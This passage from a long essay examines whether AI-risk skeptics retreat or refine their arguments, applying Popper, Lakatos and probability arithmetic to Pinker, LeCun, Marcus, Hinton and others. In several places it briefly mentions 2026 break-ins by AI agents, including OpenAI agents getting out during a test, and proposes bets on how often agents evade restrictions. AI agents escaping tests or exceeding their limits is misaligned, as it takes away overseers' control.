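If the chance of catastrophe given AGI is 10%, and the chance of AGI within some period is 5%, the combined chance is 0.5%, or 1 in 200. For the combined chance to be one in a million, as "minuscule" suggests, the chance of AGI would have to be 1 in 100,000. Not knowing how to build AGI doesn't justify a figure that low. They also write that there is no evidence that AI systems could work out how to build AGI, but METR's judgment that AI is probably responsible for most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic is some evidence, though far from proof.

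People who treat the two risks differently might argue that established physics supports the worst climate outcomes and nothing comparable supports the AI ones. This defense is strong for warming itself but weaker for catastrophic outcomes, where their case relies on tipping points that could make the damage irreversible. The timing and size of those tipping points are among the least certain parts of climate science. The gap in scientific support between the two subjects is therefore widest on the trend and narrower on the extremes, which are what people make a claim about when they call a risk "not dangerous".

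Six authors are too few to generalize from, but they do count against Yampolskiy's suggestion that people who are skeptical in one domain of science, such as evolution, tend to be skeptical about AI risk as well. Dubhashi and Lappin already thought the probability "exceedingly small" in their 2017 article, and nine years later Dubhashi has neither retreated through the stages nor changed his conclusion.

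### One group or nine

Bregman's list applies only if there is a single group of AI skeptics who could have moved through its stages. Casey Newton had described something like such a group in December 2024, in the same article that criticized Marcus. He divided AI's critics into a camp that thinks AI "is fake and sucks" and another, which he joined, that thinks it is real and dangerous. By his account, the first camp argues that language models only predict and do not understand, that making them larger is bringing smaller gains, that these limits are permanent, and that the industry will therefore never earn its money back.

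Benjamin Riley, an educator who calls himself an AI skeptic, replied within days with *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?* (Riley, 2024). It sorted the skeptics into groups that included cognitive scientists, linguists, artists, teachers, scholars of technology and oppression, and "neo-Luddites". The programmer Simon Willison, whom Riley listed in one of the groups, counted at least nine of them in *11th December 2024* (Willison, 2024). For nearly every group, Riley asked whether its members think that AI is fake or that it sucks. He answered no each time except for the neo-Luddites, for whom he answered "kind of". When he pressed Newton for skeptics other than Marcus, Newton named only the journalist Ed Zitron and the site Pivot to AI, both from the neo-Luddite group.

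Others also found the two camps too narrow. In *Weighing in on Casey Newton's "AI is fake and sucks" debate*, Karpf says that AI is real but the hype around it is manufactured, a view that fits neither camp. Marcus writes in *Casey (Newton) Strikes Out* that Newton stood by his framing.

Riley's list is, as he says, one participant's impression. It also sorts people partly by profession, which can make them look more divided than they are. Newton could fairly answer that a cognitive scientist and a neo-Luddite may both doubt that larger language models will lead to AGI, so it makes sense to count them together on that capability claim.

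Only one of the wings Riley describes, the "Princeton school" of Narayanan and Kapoor, is defined by the belief that AI won't kill everyone. Riley places Bender and Gebru among scholars who regard AI's power, and the power of the companies building it, as significant and dangerous. Newton wrote that both of the camps he describes agree AI "could go really, really badly". So when Bender says "parrot", Zitron says "bubble" and Narayanan says "it won't kill us", they are three people expressing different views, and none of them has necessarily changed their mind.

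## How to tell a retreat from a refinement

Dated quotations can show that a person changed their argument, but not whether the change was reasonable. Philosophers of science have long worked on a similar problem, because scientists also keep theories that observations seem to have refuted, and they are sometimes right to do so. Karl Popper and Imre Lakatos proposed standards for judging such cases, and these standards apply to both skeptics and their critics.

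### Popper on rescuing a theory

In *Conjectures and Refutations*, Popper (1962) recalls noticing, as a young man in Vienna in 1919, that admirers of Marx, Freud and the psychologist Alfred Adler could explain anything that happened. He once told Adler about a child whose case did not seem to fit Adler's theory of inferiority feelings, and Adler explained it easily without having seen the child. Einstein's theory of gravitation, by contrast, predicted that starlight would bend near the sun, and it would have failed if astronomers had found no bending during the eclipse of 1919. Popper concluded that a scientific theory must forbid something, and that a confirmation counts only if the prediction was risky.

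After a failed test, supporters can still rescue a theory by adding an ad hoc assumption, one made up for the purpose. Popper thought this was always possible, but that it lowered or destroyed the theory's scientific status. In *Falsifiability*, a chapter of his earlier book *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, he lists four ways of rescuing a theory: adding an assumption, changing a definition, doubting the observer, and doubting the theorist's ability. He accepts a new assumption if it makes the theory easier to test, because the theory then rules out more than before.

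In 2009, climate scientists were accused of misconduct on the basis of their stolen emails. Nine investigations found the allegations groundless, but the Republican congressman James Sensenbrenner called the exonerations a "whitewash". Lewandowsky, Cook and Lloyd (2016), in *The ‘Alice in Wonderland’ mechanics of the rejection of (climate) science*, call this kind of reasoning self-sealing, because it turns evidence against a belief into evidence for it. Some official inquiries are whitewashes, so the accusation is not absurd. To make it testable, an accuser would have to say which investigators he would trust, or what documents a cover-up should have left behind. If he takes every acquittal as proof of a larger conspiracy, no finding could count against his claim.

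In AI debates, the easiest way to rescue a failed claim is to change a definition. Suppose someone says that computers will never reason and then, after a model proves a hard theorem, says that real reasoning requires consciousness. The new claim may be true, but it differs from the first, and no proof or exam result could count against it. Popper allows people to change their definitions if they say so and then test the theory again as if it were new. An enthusiast who predicts AGI by a certain year, and then weakens the definition to fit whatever the latest model can do, breaks the same rule.

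The claim that models succeed by memorizing does better by Popper's standard. It is an added assumption, but it makes the skeptic's view easier to test because it predicts that models will fail on unfamiliar problems. Someone who made that prediction risked being wrong, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis later counted against it.

### Lakatos on a series of theories

The philosopher Imre Lakatos thought Popper's standard would condemn a lot of good science. In 1543 Copernicus put the sun at the center of the planets' orbits. If he was right, the nearest stars should shift slightly against the more distant ones as the Earth orbits the sun. Astronomers could not detect any shift until 1838, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* recounts, but they had accepted the theory long before then. They also kept Newton's theory for decades after finding that Mercury's orbit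 did not quite fit it. Lakatos thought they were right to keep it until Einstein offered something better.

Lakatos therefore judged a whole series of theories, which he called a research program. Each program has a hard core of claims that its supporters refuse to give up and a protective belt of other assumptions that they adjust when a prediction fails. Logic allows this, because a failed prediction shows only that something in the core or the belt is wrong. Lakatos judged a program by the results of these adjustments. It is progressive if its new versions predict surprising facts that rival programs do not, and some of those predictions come true. It is degenerating if the new versions only explain what people already know, or if their predictions keep failing. His 1973 lecture *Science and Pseudoscience* gives Marxism as an example of degeneration. Marx's followers had expected the first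 socialist revolution in the most industrialized society, and explained only afterward why it had come in Russia.

Greenhouse theory has been progressive in this sense. In 1967 Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald calculated that extra carbon dioxide would warm the surface but cool the stratosphere, and later measurements found both effects. A brighter sun should have warmed the stratosphere too. Some skeptics also made bold predictions, including a coming ice age, but these did badly. Lewandowsky and colleagues cite an analysis of hypothetical bets on global temperature, in which the side expecting warming won every possible 15-year bet since 1970. A skeptic would be defending a degenerating program if they predicted cooling, called the warming natural once that prediction had failed, and called it harmless once that claim had failed too. Lukewarmers do better in one respect, because they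 forecast slow warming, which measurements can contradict.

An AI skeptic's hard core might be that learning from text can't produce real intelligence. The protective belt would then include a list of tasks at which models should fail. The skeptic can reasonably remove a task after a model succeeds at it. But if the list only gets shorter, and always after the fact, the program is degenerating. To make it progressive, the skeptic would have to predict limits that others did not expect. Anyone who said early on that models would master checkable work long before they developed good judgment deserves credit for predicting the gap that METR found.

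People who warn about AI also have a hard core, the claim that a capable system with the wrong goals could be catastrophic. Some of them now worry less about machines that take requests literally than about machines that understand people but don't care. Their old writings can show whether they had the second worry all along. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 support their program to the extent that it led them to expect such behavior, and much less if they only saw it as confirmation afterward.

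Lakatos did not think it dishonest to stay with a degenerating program and try to revive it, provided that its supporters keep its record public. He pointed out that a new program may take decades to produce results. His standard is hard to apply because he did not say how long is too long to wait. It is more useful than Popper's rule for judging a long series of changes in an argument, but less useful for judging a single change.

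### Kettles, dogs and changes of mind

Freud told a story about a man whose neighbor accused him of returning a borrowed kettle damaged. The man replied that he had returned it undamaged, that it was already damaged when he borrowed it, and that he had never borrowed it. Any one of these defenses might have worked, but they can't all be true, so anyone who asserts all three is saying something false.

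Lawyers do something similar, and it is respectable. In 1978 the Texas trial lawyer Richard Haynes told a meeting of attorneys how he would answer a man who sued him over a dog bite. He would say that his dog didn't bite, that in the alternative it was tied up that night, and that he didn't believe the man had really been bitten. All three statements could be true at once. But Haynes finished with a fourth defense, that he didn't have a dog, which contradicts the first two, just as the excuses in the kettle story contradict each other.

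"The planet isn't warming, and if it were, the warming would do no harm" is an argument in the alternative. The second half does not take back the first, and only says what would follow if the first were wrong. A person can hold several such doubts, none of them very strong, and still reach a confident conclusion. Suppose a skeptic thinks there is a 70% chance that the planet is warming, a 60% chance that people are the cause if it is, and a 50% chance of serious harm if they are. The chance of serious man-made harm is then

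0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 21%

If better thermometers make this skeptic certain that the planet is warming, the first factor becomes 1 and the chance rises to 30%. The other two doubts are as strong as before, and the skeptic can still reasonably raise them. But the skeptic should be somewhat less confident in the conclusion, because one of the reasons for it is gone.

Someone who has really changed their mind says the old claim was wrong and stops making it, as Richard Muller did about the temperature record. People who argue in the alternative may never have been sure of the claim that was refuted, so they have less to take back. Short extracts can make both look like kettle logic, because they often leave out the retraction or the "if". A critic who finds two conflicting statements should therefore check whether either came between them.

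### Whose contradictions

Lewandowsky and colleagues argue that climate denial as a whole resembles the kettle defense. They examine seven pairs of conflicting arguments in detail and say that more than a hundred exist. For example, skeptics claim both that nobody can measure global temperature accurately and that warming stopped in 1998, which only an accurate record could show.

Another pair concerns climate sensitivity. Skeptics prefer low estimates, around 1.5°C, but also point out that the climate has changed before. Past changes mostly began with small variations in sunlight, and a climate that barely responds to extra heat would not have changed so much. A skeptic could answer that sunlight acts through an additional mechanism that carbon dioxide doesn't trigger. Popper's rule allows that answer if the skeptic says how to detect the mechanism.

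Lewandowsky and colleagues think opposition to cutting emissions unites these arguments. An argument is useful to opponents if it suggests a flaw in the case for cuts, even if it doesn't fit with the other arguments.

The contradictions may lie between people. If one skeptic distrusts thermometers and another trusts them and sees a pause in warming, neither has contradicted himself. Treating them as one person is the same kind of mistake as overlooking a composition effect. In their first reply to this objection, Lewandowsky and colleagues argue that individuals contradict themselves too. In a single book, the Australian geologist Ian Plimer wrote that "CO2 keeps our planet warm" and that "Temperature and CO2 are not connected." They list nine more pairs of contradictory statements, from Plimer, John Christy, Anthony Watts and the British campaigner Christopher Monckton.

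Plimer's two sentences are hard to reconcile, but some of the other pairs are less clearly contradictory. Monckton wrote that temperatures had barely changed since 2001, and elsewhere that NASA's surface record exaggerated the warming. Both could be true, since a record that exaggerates warming could hide a halt. Lewandowsky and colleagues concede this in a footnote but still list the statements as contradictory. Watts co-wrote a 2011 paper describing how climatologists remove biases from temperature records, and in 2013 he said that people in business "go to jail for such manipulations of data". He may have accepted the methods in general and objected to one use of them.

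The list shows that some skeptics contradict themselves, but not how many do or how often. Lewandowsky and colleagues selected the pairs because they conflict. They did not count contradictions in a random sample of skeptics' writing or compare that count with one from an equal amount of writing by people who accept the science.

Their second reply is that a contradiction between people still matters if nobody tries to resolve it. Climate scientists who disagreed about the slowdown in warming after 1998 argued about it in journals. According to this reply, skeptics do not debate one another's incompatible claims. Where that is true, it suggests that skeptics care more about the conclusion than about the reasons for it. But it is not always true, since Rahmstorf saw the three camps quarreling ferociously on internet forums.

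Researchers have measured individual incoherence more carefully among believers in conspiracy theories. Earlier studies had found that the more people believed Princess Diana was murdered, the more they also believed she had faked her death. Van Prooijen and colleagues showed that this correlation came mostly from people who rejected both theories, and that on average under 3% of participants endorsed two incompatible ones. Miani, Cruz and Lewandowsky (2026), in *Still very much dead and alive*, answered that belief comes in degrees. Someone who has lost their keys can reasonably think there is a 50% chance the keys are in the front door and a 50% chance they are in the kitchen. A person is incoherent only if the chances they give to incompatible explanations add up to more than 100%.

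Miani and colleagues applied this standard to eight earlier studies with 8,590 participants. Among people who scored high on conspiracy belief, 58% were incoherent about at least one pair of theories, compared with 11% of those who scored low. The standard is strict for survey answers because it treats "agree" on a five-point scale as 75% and "unsure" as 50%, so a person who agrees with one theory and is unsure about its rival counts as incoherent. But Miani and colleagues also asked 469 people directly for probabilities in questions about invented events, and conspiracy belief was again associated with incoherence.

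None of this measures how incoherent climate skeptics are, and the invented events were deliberately unrelated to climate change. It is still fair to hold skeptics to the same standard. A person who thinks there is a 40% chance that the planet isn't warming and a 35% chance that it is warming naturally is coherent, even though both figures fit the evidence badly.

### When one probability falls as another rises

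AI skeptics can keep their conclusion without contradicting themselves at any one time, by changing two estimates at once. The risk over some fixed period is again a product:

overall risk = P(capable AI) × P(catastrophe given capable AI)

Suppose a skeptic thinks capable AI has a 5% chance of arriving and a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe if it does, for an overall risk of 1%. Then AI improves quickly, and the skeptic raises the first estimate to 80%.

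| | P(capable AI) | P(catastrophe given capable AI) | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 5% | 20% | 1% |
| After rapid progress, same view of the danger | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| After rapid progress, overall risk kept at 1% | 80% | 1.25% | 1% |

To go on saying that the risk is 1%, the skeptic must cut the second figure from 20% to 1.25%, a sixteenfold drop. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities, gives the strength of evidence that this requires. In odds, 20% is 1 to 4 and 1.25% is 1 to 79, so the odds must fall by a factor of

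(1/4) ÷ (1/79) = 79/4 ≈ 20

The skeptic therefore needs evidence that is about 20 times as likely if capable AI would be safe as if it would be catastrophic. The progress that raised the first figure doesn't automatically provide this evidence, because a system can become more capable without becoming safer. An offsetting revision lowers one probability just as another rises, so that the overall risk estimate stays the same. People can make one without noticing if they have a settled feeling that the risk is about 1% and adjust the probabilities to fit.

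A second skeptic, who always put the chance of catastrophe given capable AI at 1.25%, has no drop to explain. But the same progress raises their estimate of the overall risk from 5% × 1.25%, or about 0.06% (1 in 1,600), to 80% × 1.25%, or 1%. That is a sixteenfold increase, the same as the first skeptic would have seen with an unchanged view of the danger. "I never thought it was dangerous" is a good answer to the charge of offsetting, but it doesn't justify being exactly as unconcerned as before.

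Something similar happened in a climate experiment that Cook and Lewandowsky published in 2016. They told people that 97% of climate scientists agree on the basic science. The strongest supporters of free markets then believed less in human-caused warming, even though strong evidence of agreement should usually make the science more believable. These participants had come to trust climate scientists less, which let them accept that the scientists agreed without accepting their conclusion. This can be consistent with Bayes' rule if a person already suspects the scientists of colluding. So following the rule doesn't guarantee a sensible answer, and a critic may have to dispute the suspicion.

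An offsetting revision is legitimate when the systems that arrived also taught people something about their safety. The 20% was an average over every kind of capable AI that might have been built. Suppose the first skeptic had thought there was a 60% chance that it would be a machine pursuing hand-written goals, with a 30% chance of catastrophe, and a 40% chance that it would learn from human writing, with a 5% chance of catastrophe:

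0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 5% = 20%

If the second kind arrives, the skeptic should lower their estimate to 5%, even though they haven't changed their mind about either kind. The evidence that language models are fairly easy to steer could then lower that estimate further, depending on how well it applies to stronger models. At 5%, the overall risk is 80% × 5%, or 4%. That is a quarter of what it would be with no revision, but still four times the original 1%. The total could end up exactly where it started, but only by coincidence, and someone whose total never moves through several such changes would need a coincidence each time.

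Some skeptics should raise the second figure. If they expected capable AI to be safe because researchers would have fifty years to prepare, and it now looks likely within five years, they have lost part of their reason for expecting safety.

Pessimists can make the same mistake in reverse. Suppose someone puts the chance of capable AI at 80% and the chance of catastrophe given capable AI at 20%, for an overall risk of 16%. Then progress stalls, and the chance of capable AI falls to 20%. Keeping the overall risk at 16% would mean raising the chance of catastrophe given capable AI to 80%, which requires evidence 16 times more likely if capable AI would lead to catastrophe than if it would not. A stall isn't such evidence, and it may even lower that chance by allowing more time for safety research.

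### Questions to put to a skeptic

Four questions cover most of what Popper, Lakatos and the arithmetic require. They work equally well on people who warn about a danger.

1. Did the person hold the new argument before the old one failed? If so, they did not invent it to save the conclusion. If not, they may still have had good reason to adopt it.
2. Did the conclusion weaken? An argument that carried any weight should take some confidence with it when it fails.
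3. What new evidence came in, and does it support the new argument? Strong evidence of safety can justify an unchanged conclusion. Evidence that AI is more capable than expected can't do so by itself.
4. What would count against the new position? A measurement, a date or a bet is a better answer than a promise to keep an open mind.

The second and third questions matter most together. A person who has lost an argument, found no new evidence and kept the same confidence has retreated, even if they mentioned the replacement argument years ago. The fourth question is the hardest for both sides of the AI debate, because only a catastrophe could conclusively refute the claim that there won't be one. Both sides can still predict intermediate outcomes, such as how often agents will break rules under stated safeguards.

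The answers do not settle whether the position is true. Popper wanted to separate science from pseudoscience, but he acknowledged that science often errs and that pseudoscience "may happen to stumble on the truth". A skeptic could dismiss the danger of AI for five bad reasons in a row, and AI could still turn out to be safe. The astronomers who kept Newton's theory reasoned well, but the theory was wrong. The test is more useful to readers who can't judge the arguments and have to decide whose judgment to trust. Three retreats are a good reason not to take someone's word for a fourth claim, but anyone able to check the evidence for that claim should still do so.

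## AI skeptics who changed their arguments or their conclusions

On September 20, 2026, Scott Alexander challenged the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker to a public debate about AI. Pinker declined in an open letter, Alexander answered with his own, and in November Pinker replied with a long essay. Alexander complained, among other things, that Pinker had underestimated each new generation of language models since 2019 and stubbornly kept his view. Pinker has written about the dangers of AI since at least 2015, and his texts show which of his arguments came first and whether his conclusion weakened when some of them failed. They also give some idea of what evidence he relied on and what could count against his view.

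### Pinker before language models

Pinker's argument that AI is not dangerous is older than any of the doubts Alexander lists. In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (2015), he wrote that "Being smart is not the same as wanting something." He made the same argument in his book *Enlightenment Now* (2018), and the Popular Science article *We're told to fear robots* reprints much of it. There he compares the fear of AI to a worry that jet planes will one day swoop down and seize our cattle because they fly better than eagles.

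The book also addresses the fear that a machine will pursue a badly worded goal literally, for example by flooding a town to maintain the water level behind a dam. Pinker called such scenarios self-refuting. He argued that they require people brilliant enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to put it in charge without testing it, and a machine that can rewire brains but misunderstands a simple instruction. He wrote that working out what a speaker means is part of intelligence.

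Language models have largely confirmed that claim, though Pinker did not expect them to. In 2022 he wrote that GPT-3, OpenAI's model at the time, was not even set up to take in or express intentions, because its designers had skipped the hard work of deciding how to represent them.

His doubts about capability also go back to 2015. He accepted that a machine could in principle exceed the human mind, but thought that nobody would have a lasting economic reason to build one. He joked that human-level AI was still 15 to 25 years away, "just as it always has been", mocking a range that runs from 2030 to 2040. In one short essay, he granted that AGI was possible, doubted that it would come soon and denied that it would be dangerous. He made these arguments at the same time, so he cannot have invented "not dangerous" to replace "not soon" after it failed.

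Pinker's argument about safeguards, however, did depend on timing. He expected engineers to build them in as they went along. For that to fail, he wrote, AI would have to "descend upon us faster than we can design fail-safe precautions", and in reality progress was "hype-defyingly slow". By his own account, this argument gets weaker as progress gets faster, unlike his argument about motives, which works at any speed.

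### The doubts Alexander collected

Pinker made several claims about capability that have since failed, and one that was wrong when he made it.

| Year | Pinker's claim | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Nobody will have a lasting economic reason to build human-level AI | Several large companies are trying to build it |
| 2018 | As far as he knows, there are no projects to build AGI | DeepMind and OpenAI already had that goal |
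| 2022 | He doubts that each larger GPT model will avoid the last one's blunders | Later models avoided most of the blunders then under discussion |
| 2023 | Language models will improve, but probably not exponentially | METR's time horizons have grown exponentially |

Alexander (2026) writes in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that at each stage Pinker seems to have found it "implausible that AI would get more intelligent than it was already". Pinker's texts contradict this. In 2018 he wrote that the programs would surely get better, and in 2022 he predicted "better and better gadgets".

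Alexander also shortens Pinker's 2023 statement, from a Harvard Gazette interview titled *Will ChatGPT supplant us as writers, thinkers?* The full sentence begins, "I doubt it will improve exponentially, but it will improve," and Alexander quotes only the first half. The interviewer had asked about exponential improvement, so Pinker was disputing the rate, though he was still wrong about it, at least by METR's measure.

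Alexander's charge about 2019 rests on a statement that he selected himself. Pinker's essay from that year, *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, mostly describes existing systems. Pinker wrote that they worked where training data were plentiful, success was easy to measure and the task needed no stepwise or abstract reasoning. That was a reasonable description of most AI in 2019. But it was also one of his reasons to doubt a sudden AI takeover, and that reason no longer held once models could reason in steps.

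Pinker expressed his 2022 doubt in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (2022), an exchange that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson hosted on his blog. Gary Marcus had found that GPT-3 failed at very simple problems, such as counting trophies on a table, and Alexander had predicted that larger models would get them right. Pinker replied, "Perhaps, though I doubt it", because a huge training set could at best make up for the lack of a model of the world. He added that even if Alexander were right, this would not show that GPT models were approaching AGI, "whatever that is". It counts in Pinker's favor that he made this second argument before his forecast failed, but it also meant that the failure would not undermine his conclusion.

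Aaronson tried to make superintelligence concrete by imagining a machine that says whatever Einstein would say, but thinks a thousand times faster. Pinker raised two objections. The number of possible theories grows exponentially with their complexity, so searching a thousand times faster barely helps. Science also has to wait for experiments, which faster thinking doesn't speed up. Aaronson answered the first objection by pointing out that the machine already had Einstein's talent for finding shortcuts before anyone sped it up. The second objection is better and still applies to physics and medicine, but it has little force in mathematics, where a proof needs no experiment.

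A month later Pinker wrote that one could define superintelligence, and even recognize it, just as one could recognize Superman, but that it was not physically possible. Aaronson replied in *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!* (2022) that this was a "big departure" from Pinker's earlier position as he had understood it, that nobody could recognize such a thing at all. If Pinker did change his position, the new one is better by Popper's standard, because an observation could refute the claim that superintelligence will never exist but not the claim that the term is meaningless.

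Aaronson then asked Pinker whether he thought machines that could do everything important better than people were thousands of years away, or might come this century and still be nothing to worry about. The first answer would be a claim about capability and the second a claim about danger. In the Gazette interview seven months later, Pinker called AGI "incoherent" and again compared superintelligence to Superman's powers. He expected that people would probably always beat machines at some challenges. That prediction is testable but vague about which challenges.

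### What Pinker kept in 2026

Pinker has not softened his conclusion. In 2015 he called fears of computers running amok a waste of emotional energy. In March 2023 *Steven Pinker on existential risk*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, quoted him as saying that discussions of the threat were "unmoored from evolutionary biology, cognitive psychology, real AI" and much else. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) stands by his view that most of the doom scenarios are "preposterous", including the one in which a machine turns people into paper clips.

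In that letter he repeats his 2018 argument that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others. Alexander answers that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent still, and that nobody has a good reason to place the ceiling just below human level. He adds that abilities tend to go together. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, researchers have found something similar in rats and other primates, and the AI models that translate best also write the best sonnets.

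Pinker had addressed the human version of this point in 2022. He compared general intelligence to a magazine's overall rating for a car, which is useful to a buyer but does not explain how engines work or predict a "supervehicle". He is right that a rating is not a mechanism, but cars can still improve in every respect at once. So can language models, and Alexander's claim about capability requires only that. Even if Alexander is right about capability, that would not refute Pinker's argument that a smart machine need not want to harm anyone.

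The evidence on how AI systems behave has changed more than Pinker's conclusion has. In 2018 and 2019, he counted it as reassuring that no program had "made a move toward taking over the lab". The break-ins of July 2026 fell far short of taking over a lab, and people disagree about their cause, but if the absence of such moves was evidence of safety, the break-ins must be some evidence of danger. They also weaken his assumption that testing will come before danger, because OpenAI's agents got out during a test.

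Pinker's *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026) opens with the AI 2027 scenario, which Alexander helped write and in which an AI exterminates humanity. Pinker notes that Alexander has put the chance of extinction by AI at between one in five and one in three, and that 2027, the scenario's "modal (most likely) year", was then about six weeks away. The second point is a little unfair, because 2027 was the most likely year for AGI to arrive, and the passage Pinker quotes puts the killing in mid-2030. But the forecast does have a date, and if 2027 ends without AGI, Alexander should give readers the same kind of explanation he wants from Pinker.

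In *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satire in Rand's voice, the literary scholar Hollis Robbins (2026) reports that Alexander and Pinker agree that AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it but not ban it. She also reports that Pinker treats AI's dependence on people for chips and electricity as insurance against an apocalypse. This is another argument from 2018, when he called a machine without human help "an impotent brain in a vat". Pinker had already accepted that AI has dangers in 2022, when he listed mass unemployment, unfair sorting of people and deception.

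Pinker has not changed his view of the danger from AI. It is hard to say that he refined his argument, though, because he had said that progress was slow enough for safeguards to come in time, and when progress turned out to be fast, his language stayed as strong as before.

Pinker could reply that his case always relied almost entirely on the argument about motives, so losing the others barely weakened it. His case would then depend on a single argument. The usual critics of that argument accept most of it and object only that a machine might seek power as a means to some other goal. Pinker also wrote in September that bets between rationalists should be about "verifiable predictions". A bet on how often AI agents will evade their restrictions would test his view better than another argument about what intelligence means.

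### LeCun and Marcus

*Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 *Scientific American* article by Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, makes much the same argument about danger as Pinker does. LeCun told the BBC in June 2023 that the idea of AI taking over the world was "preposterously ridiculous", and in October 2024 he told the *Wall Street Journal* that worries about an existential threat were "complete B.S."

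His predictions about AI capabilities have a mixed record. On a podcast in January 2022, he said that no text explains that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, so even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn it. Within about a year, chatbots were correctly answering that the object would move. He has also shortened his timeline slightly. In March 2024 he expected human-level AI to take at least a decade and probably much longer, and that October he said it might be about ten years away.

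LeCun's reason for expecting AI to be safe applies to a different kind of AI from today's. He thinks language models are a dead end and can't be made reliably controllable. He proposes instead machines that predict the consequences of their actions and plan within built-in limits, and in late 2025 he left Meta to start a company to build them. But the agents of 2026 are still based on language models. If he is right that these models are hard to control but wrong that they would never become very capable, he should be more worried than he was. His view of the danger stayed the same in his statements up to 2025, but those all predate the break-ins, so they can't show how he has responded.

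Gary Marcus doesn't fit the sequence, because he never argued that advanced AI would be safe. In a 2013 *New Yorker* article he wrote that machines would probably surpass people at almost everything before the end of the century, and that the real question was what values they would have. In 2019 he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis argued in *Rebooting AI* that it was too early to worry about superintelligence. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models.

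In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) responded to Jacob Coxon, a former employee of OpenAI and Anthropic who had said on television that the human species might not be here in five years. Marcus called this kind of scenario an absurd fantasy, but wrote that many risks from AI were real and defended Coxon against personal attacks. This is compatible with what Marcus wrote in 2013, because a person can take superintelligence seriously and still think extinction by 2030 very unlikely.

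Marcus has been less willing to give up his claim that deep learning was hitting a wall. In June 2022, 442 researchers published a large set of tests showing that some abilities improved as models grew and others did not. In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, Marcus took this as support for his essay, writing that "The stuff that isn't scaling is the 'wall'." By that definition, there will be a wall as long as models fail at anything. According to the blog New Savanna, Marcus claimed vindication in November 2024, after Microsoft's chief executive acknowledged a debate about whether scaling still worked.

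Events since then have counted against Marcus's view. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) revisits his March 2025 article, which named four drivers of AI progress. The one Marcus most doubted was pretraining, the stage at which developers train a model on enormous amounts of text. Todd finds that all four have kept working so far. He also admits that his own forecasts were too slow, so Marcus was one of many who underestimated AI.

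Unlike most of his opponents, Marcus has made predictions that others can check. In May 2022 he listed five things that AI would not be able to do by 2029 and offered to bet Elon Musk $100,000. They included cooking competently in an unfamiliar kitchen and converting proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check. He would concede if AI managed three of the five. His prediction about cooking still looks safe, but AI seems close to being able to convert the proofs. Aaronson noticed that the probabilities Marcus and Alexander wrote down for 2030 differed much less than their rhetoric suggested.

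Marcus's views on the dangers of AI have stayed fairly constant. He has defended a slogan about its capabilities by changing what the slogan means, which is a small retreat, but he has also made bets about those capabilities that could prove him wrong.

### Hinton, Bengio and Hofstadter

Aaronson is a skeptic who changed his conclusion. In a comment reproduced in New Savanna's *No one had predicted GPT-3. How do you update your priors?* (2022), he admits that he "utterly failed to predict the deep learning revolution". He had thought it absurd that human-level AI would emerge once computers were fast enough, because someone would first have to work out what to do with the speed, and that might take centuries. After this turned out to be wrong, he took a year's leave to work on AI safety at OpenAI.

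Geoffrey Hinton changed his mind about timing in a similar way. In a 2015 *New Yorker* article, he expected human-level AI no sooner than 2070. When he left Google in 2023, he told the *New York Times* that he had thought machines smarter than people were "30 to 50 years or even longer away" but no longer thought so. His two main reasons were that language models know far more than any one person despite having far fewer connections than a brain, and that many copies of a model can each learn something different and then share it almost at once, which people can't do. The writer Andrew Doyle reports that Hinton later put the chance of human extinction from AI at roughly 10 to 20% within thirty years.

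Hinton's new timing is a refinement, because he stated his old estimate, abandoned it and explained why. It is less clear that the same evidence supports his estimate of the probability of extinction. The ability of copies to pool their knowledge is a reason to expect AI to surpass people, but it is not evidence about what goals AI will have. If it is fair to ask Pinker why his conclusion didn't change, it is equally fair to ask Hinton why more capable models should make extinction more likely. The best answer is that people now have much less time to learn how to control something smarter than themselves. That justifies more worry, but nobody can derive a figure of 10 or 20% from it.

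Hinton was never much of an optimist about AI. In the 2015 article he said that he expected political systems to use it to terrorize people, but that he kept working on it because the prospect of discovery was "too sweet". He had underestimated how fast AI would advance more than how much harm it could do.

Yoshua Bengio wrote in an August 2023 essay on his website that he had known the arguments about catastrophic risk for years, including those in Stuart Russell's book, without taking them to heart. He thought this was partly because people want to feel good about their work and don't like to hear that it may be harmful. ChatGPT changed his mind because it handled language far better than he had expected. He had believed human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, and came to think it was probably 5 to 20 years away.

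This is also a refinement about timing. Because he was talking about himself, his remarks about motive show that an expert can understand an argument and still resist it for reasons unrelated to its quality. They don't show that the argument is right, or that other skeptics share his motive.

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) that a program able to beat anyone at chess would need general intelligence. IBM's Deep Blue, which could only play chess, disproved this by beating the world champion in 1997. In June 2022, Hofstadter published examples in *The Economist* of GPT-3 giving confident answers to nonsensical questions. Aaronson reports that in the emails of that period Hofstadter, like Pinker and Marcus, was more impressed by the model's blunders than by its abilities, but alone among those critics was "terrified" of what such systems would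 become.

A year later, in a podcast interview, Hofstadter described how it felt to have his "core beliefs about the world start collapsing". He had always thought machines that could rival people were too far off to worry about. Advances in chess, then Go, then translation, and finally ChatGPT and GPT-4, gradually changed his mind. He expected machines to become as incomprehensible to people as people are to cockroaches.

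Hofstadter is a clear case of refinement on capability, since he gave up a decades-old belief after a series of specific failures. But he already feared AI before he changed his mind. According to his former student Melanie Mitchell, he told Google's engineers in 2014 that AI terrified him, partly because he dreaded finding out that the human mind was easy to copy. He fears that AI will eclipse people, which is different from forecasting that it will kill them, so there is too little evidence to say how he rates the chance of a catastrophe.

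### People who became less worried

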